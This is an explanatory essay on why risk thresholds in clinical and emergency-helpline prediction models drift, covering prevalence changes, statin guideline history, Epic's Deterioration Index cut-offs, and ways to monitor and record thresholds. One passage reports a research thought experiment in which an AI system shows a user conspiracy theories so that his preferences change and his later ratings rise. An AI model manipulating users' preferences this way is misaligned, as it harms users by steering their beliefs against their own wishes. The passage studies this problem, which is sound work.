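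In practice, a change in prevalence often spoils a model's calibration. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model for predicting the larger aneurysms caused by Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the arteries of the heart. These aneurysms affected 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou. The researchers corrected the model by multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor. If the children with these aneurysms had similar characteristics in both cities, and so did the children without them, the factor would be about 4.4, and a child with a 5% risk in Suzhou would have a 19% risk in Fuzhou.

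### When the consequences shift

If a better treatment doubles the benefit of acting, a harm ratio of 9 becomes 18, and the threshold should fall from 10% to 1/19, or about 5.3%. Halving the harm of needless treatment would have the same effect.

Better treatment for people the system missed can also raise the threshold. If doctors learned to treat late ovarian cancers so well that the harm of a missed one fell from 95 to 55, the threshold for operating would rise from 6% to 11%.

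A threshold can also go out of date because the evidence about consequences improves, even if the consequences themselves stay the same. NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) reports that about 16% of people on high-intensity statins have muscle pain, but that the statin is the likely cause in only about one in 12 of them, or roughly 1.3% of users. An analyst who had attributed all the pain to statins would have overestimated this harm twelvefold and set the threshold too high.

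A calibration plot will not show that a threshold is out of date, because the model may still predict heart attacks well. Someone has to review the assumptions about benefit and harm used to set the threshold.

### When people's values shift

People may come to weigh missed cases and false alarms differently, and a system fitted to their old answers will then serve them badly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems closely aligned with users' past preferences will become steadily less aligned as society changes. Developers can keep asking people what they want, but this is less straightforward if the system has influenced their answers.

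*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a user called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it makes him like them, so each later one scores +100. A system that maximises the total score, with each score based on what Bob wants at the time, will convert him if it expects to interact with him for more than two steps.

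Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it would also lock in whatever he wanted at the start. If he had begun as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each one either rewarded influence people might object to or was so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action.

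None of these thought experiments involves a threshold, but a threshold could be affected too. Dispatchers see the helpline's false alarms every day and may never hear about the emergencies it misses. After a year they might sincerely ask for a higher threshold, partly because of what they have seen while using the system. The helpline could test for this by putting the same questions to dispatchers at a service without the system, and by telling its own staff about missed cases before asking them.

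*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both how fast a system may shift people's preferences and how far it may shift them in total. A helpline that re-elicits its harm ratio every year would need both limits. If the ratio fell from 19 to 15, then to 12 and then to 9.5, each year's drop would be only about a fifth, but after three years the ratio would have halved and the threshold would have risen from 5% to 9.5%. The limits should apply only to changes that the system causes, since people may also change their minds for good reasons. It is hard to tell which changes the system caused, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right baseline for comparison depends on the setting.

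### When the cut-off moves without a decision

Hospitals often adjust cut-offs to keep the number of alarms manageable. The Deterioration Index, made by the hospital software company Epic, scores how likely a patient is to become much sicker, on a scale from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted it, and each can set its own cut-offs. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, tested it on 13,737 patients at eight American hospitals and suggested three:

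| Cut-off | Aim | Sensitivity | Predictions to review per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.4 | Catch half of the true cases | 50.2% | 48 |
| 63.9 | Highest F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value | 10.8% | 12 |
| 68.3 | Be right one time in ten | 7.9% | 10 |

None of these aims says how bad each error is. A short-staffed ward that raised its cut-off from 37.4 to 63.9 would cut its reviews per true case from 48 to 12, which sounds like a great improvement. The published rates imply that for every 100,000 predictions, it would avoid about 14,600 false alarms and lose about 270 true ones. The change therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks a missed warning is less bad than about 54 false alarms. (The index produces a new prediction every 15 minutes, so these are not separate patients, and a warning missed at noon may still come at 12:15.)

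The higher cut-off could still be right. Byrd and colleagues reviewed the records of 43 deteriorations and judged 23 clearly not preventable and another 16 unlikely to be preventable. If acting on a warning seldom helps, the benefit of acting is small and the threshold should be high. But the ward should then state this reason, so it knows to lower the cut-off again if it finds a better way to respond.

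A vendor can also change how it measures performance. Epic first evaluated the index by counting each hospital stay once, and reported an average AUC of 0.801. In late 2022 it began counting every prediction, and it now reports an AUC of 0.710. A hospital that saw only these figures might think the model had become worse, when much of the drop could come from the new way of counting. With a language model, a new version or a different reasoning setting can change the implied threshold itself, as the triage tests showed.

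The index also overstated risk. Only 2.1% of predictions above a cut-off of 37.4 were correct, or about 47 false alarms for each true one, and the ratio at the cut-off itself was probably higher. A hospital that read the score as a probability would think its harm ratio was 1.7.

### How official thresholds have moved

Medical guidelines are the best-documented cases of thresholds changing over time, because committees usually publish their reasons.

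| Date | Decision | Old threshold | New threshold | New harm ratio | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Statins, United States | 20% | 7.5% | 12 | Benefit at lower risks, few serious side effects, low price |
| 2014 | Statins, Britain | 20% | 10% | 9 | Cheap generic drugs, benefit at lower risks, safety |
| 2015 | Urgent cancer referral, England | Mostly 5% or more | 3% | 32 | Better diagnosis, weighed against the cost and harm of more referrals |
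| 2023 | Statins, Britain | 10% | 10%, or lower if the patient wishes | 9 | New evidence on side effects, limited uptake |
| 2026 | Statins, United States | 7.5% | 5%, optional from 3% | 19 | New equations, net benefit in trials from 3% |

The first two changes came mainly from new evidence about consequences. *Treatment gaps and potential cardiovascular risk reduction from expanded statin use* explains that trials had found similar relative benefits across a wide range of risks. The old American threshold covered only coronary heart disease, while the new one covered all cardiovascular disease, so the drop was larger than the difference between the percentages. Britain's 20% threshold dated from January 2006, according to *Bayesian regression discontinuity designs*. Pulse attributes the British change partly to the very low price of generic statins. A group of leading doctors opposed the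 change.

In 2023 NICE found that statins were cost-effective even below a 10% risk, but it kept the 10% threshold. Only about half of the people above it were taking cholesterol-lowering drugs, and the committee thought that treating more of that group would do more good than making more people eligible. This is a sensible way to decide where to put effort, but it has nothing to do with how bad false alarms and missed cases are. To account for this, NICE let people below 10% have a statin if they make an informed choice to take one.

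NICE's *More people could benefit from statins to reduce risk of heart attacks* (2023) also gives figures that a patient could use to judge these thresholds. If 1,000 people with a 10% risk take a statin for ten years, about 40 avoid heart disease or a stroke, so 25 people take a daily pill for each one who benefits. That number is 50 at a 5% risk and about 14 at a 20% risk.

The American threshold also fell sharply in 2026, but much of the drop comes from the new PREVENT equations. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) says that doctors can consider treatment at a PREVENT risk of 3% to 5% and should consider it from 5% to 10%. Guideline Central's summary, *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), reports that PREVENT's estimates tend to be 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, and that a threshold of 3% on the new scale covers about as many adults as 5% did on the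 old. The new 5% corresponds to a harm ratio of 19, within the range that doctors had probably been using already. In the data of Spitz and colleagues, the share of adults at intermediate or high risk even fell, from 32.7% to 28.6%.

Many more Americans are nevertheless eligible, because the guideline added other routes to treatment, such as a high 30-year risk. Anyone who looked only at the headline threshold would therefore have misjudged both the size of the change and its cause. Spitz and colleagues estimate that eligibility rose from 39.8% to 54.3% of adults aged 30 to 79, an increase of 11.2 million people. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) puts the increase at nearly 25 million, using a sample that represents three times as many adults. But *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on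 ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (2026) found a small reduction in eligibility in one long-running study group when doctors did not fully consider additional risk factors.

England's 3% threshold for cancer referral has lasted longer. It was still the national standard in 2025, when Nicholson and colleagues asked whether it was time to rethink it.

A new official threshold may also have little effect on what people do. NICE expected its 2014 change to make 4.5 million more people eligible for statins. *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing* (Pate, Emsley and van Staa, 2020) calculated the risk of everyone who started a statin at a large sample of English practices. The average risk was 20.65% in the year before the change and 20.27% in the year after. Doctors started treating slightly more people with risks between 10% and 20%,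 but fewer with risks below 10%, and the two changes largely cancelled out in the average.

### Monitoring a threshold

Few published studies of clinical AI follow a threshold after deployment, so the methods below are mostly reasoned proposals. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, reviewed AI for ovarian health and found limited evidence connecting models' outputs to preset thresholds, calibration, net benefit or clinicians' overrides. *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration* (2026) recommends re-estimating a model's threshold regularly from recent cases, but did not test this in practice. Re-estimation can itself cause drift, because if the service picks whichever cut-off keeps the number of false alarms constant, the harm ratio will change whenever the mix of patients changes.

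The helpline should calculate net benefit at its stated threshold every few months, along with the net benefit of sending everyone and of sending no one. These figures can change even when the model has not improved or become worse. In the bad winter described above, net benefit at 5% would rise from 0.034 to 0.076, while the model's advantage over the better of the two simple policies would fall from 0.034 to 0.023. Both changes come entirely from the mix of callers. Checking calibration near the threshold on the same schedule shows whether the model is part of the cause.

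Overrides are also informative if the helpline records the displayed probability and the reason for each one. Suppose dispatchers cancel most ambulances for callers with a displayed risk between 5% and 8%. If only 3% of those callers have an emergency, the dispatchers have noticed that the model overstates risk. If 6% do, the dispatchers either want a higher threshold than the official one or are short of ambulances.

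The log has to cover every case. Among patients in the English statin study with a recorded risk score, the average risk at the start of treatment seemed to fall from 21.85% to 18.65% after the 2014 change, and NICE had cited similar figures as evidence of the change's impact. But the share of new statin users with a recorded score rose from 26% to 43% in the same period. Pate and colleagues conclude that doctors had changed whose risk they recorded much more than whom they treated.

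Repeating the elicitation shows whether people's values have changed, but some answers will differ by chance. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning as they went along, and others seemed to vary at random.

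Questions close to a person's threshold are hard, so a helpline should expect many changed answers even if nobody's values have changed. The direction of the changes helps to separate a real shift from noise. If 20 of 100 people change their answer about a caller with a 4% risk, and ten change each way, the helpline can keep its threshold. If 17 of the 20 now want to keep the caller at home, chance probably doesn't explain the shift. Asking a few questions twice in the same session, as Keswani and colleagues did, shows how much noise to expect.

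### When acting hides the outcome

Preventive treatment can make an accurate model look wrong because it stops some of the events the model predicted. NICE estimates that if everyone with a 10% risk took a statin, about 6% would have heart disease or a stroke. A developer who compared the model's predictions with those results would conclude that it overstated risk, and might lower the 10% to 6%. Similar patients would then fall below the treatment threshold, go untreated and have events at the original 10% rate, so the revised model would understate their risk.

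If the service knows who took the drug and how well it works, it can recover the original risk by dividing 6% by the 60% of events that still occur, which gives 10%. This depends on the drug working as well in ordinary patients as it did in trials. The service can also run the model silently at first, as Byrd and colleagues' hospitals did, so that its scores cannot affect care. This provides a baseline that the model has not influenced, but it cannot show what happens to the model years after staff begin to use it.

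A service could also decide at random whether to treat consenting patients very close to the threshold, for whom the two options are almost equally good. Suppose 1,000 people have risks spread evenly between 9% and 11%. Treating a random half instead of the half above 10% would raise the expected number of events over ten years from 79 to 80. The extra event is a real harm, but the service could use the untreated half to check whether predicted risks near 10% are still accurate, and compare the two halves to measure how well the drug still works.

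Researchers can sometimes learn about the treatment without randomising, by comparing patients just above a threshold with similar patients just below it. This is called a *regression discontinuity* design. *Bayesian regression discontinuity designs* applies it to statins and cholesterol levels in 1,386 British men, using records from 2007 and 2008, when the threshold was 20%. The method works best if doctors follow the threshold closely, but Pate and colleagues' results suggest they often do not.

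### Keeping a dated record

People reviewing a threshold need to know why their predecessors chose it. NICE's guideline is a useful model because it marks each recommendation with the year of the evidence review and of any later amendment, and gives the committee's reasons beneath. NICE's *Update information* (2023) lists what changed and when.

The record should also name the model, because the same percentage can mean different things in different versions. NICE's 10% threshold applies to both QRISK3, its recommended risk calculator, and the older QRISK2, which some clinics still had to use. QRISK2 does not account for several conditions, including severe mental illness, and may underestimate the risk of people who have them. A patient with one of these conditions could therefore qualify for a statin at a clinic that uses QRISK3 but not at one that uses QRISK2.

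In its entry, the helpline might state that it sends an ambulance at a risk of 5%, which is a harm ratio of 19. It would explain that 5% was the median of the thresholds that patients (1%), doctors (5%) and the ambulance service (20%) wanted. It would also list the date, the people who approved the threshold, the model version, the latest calibration results and the assumed benefit and harm of a trip. It would schedule a review in 12 months, or sooner if the vendor updates the model, a treatment changes or ambulance waiting times double. Since the harm ratio is in a rule outside the model, the helpline could change it on the day of the review.
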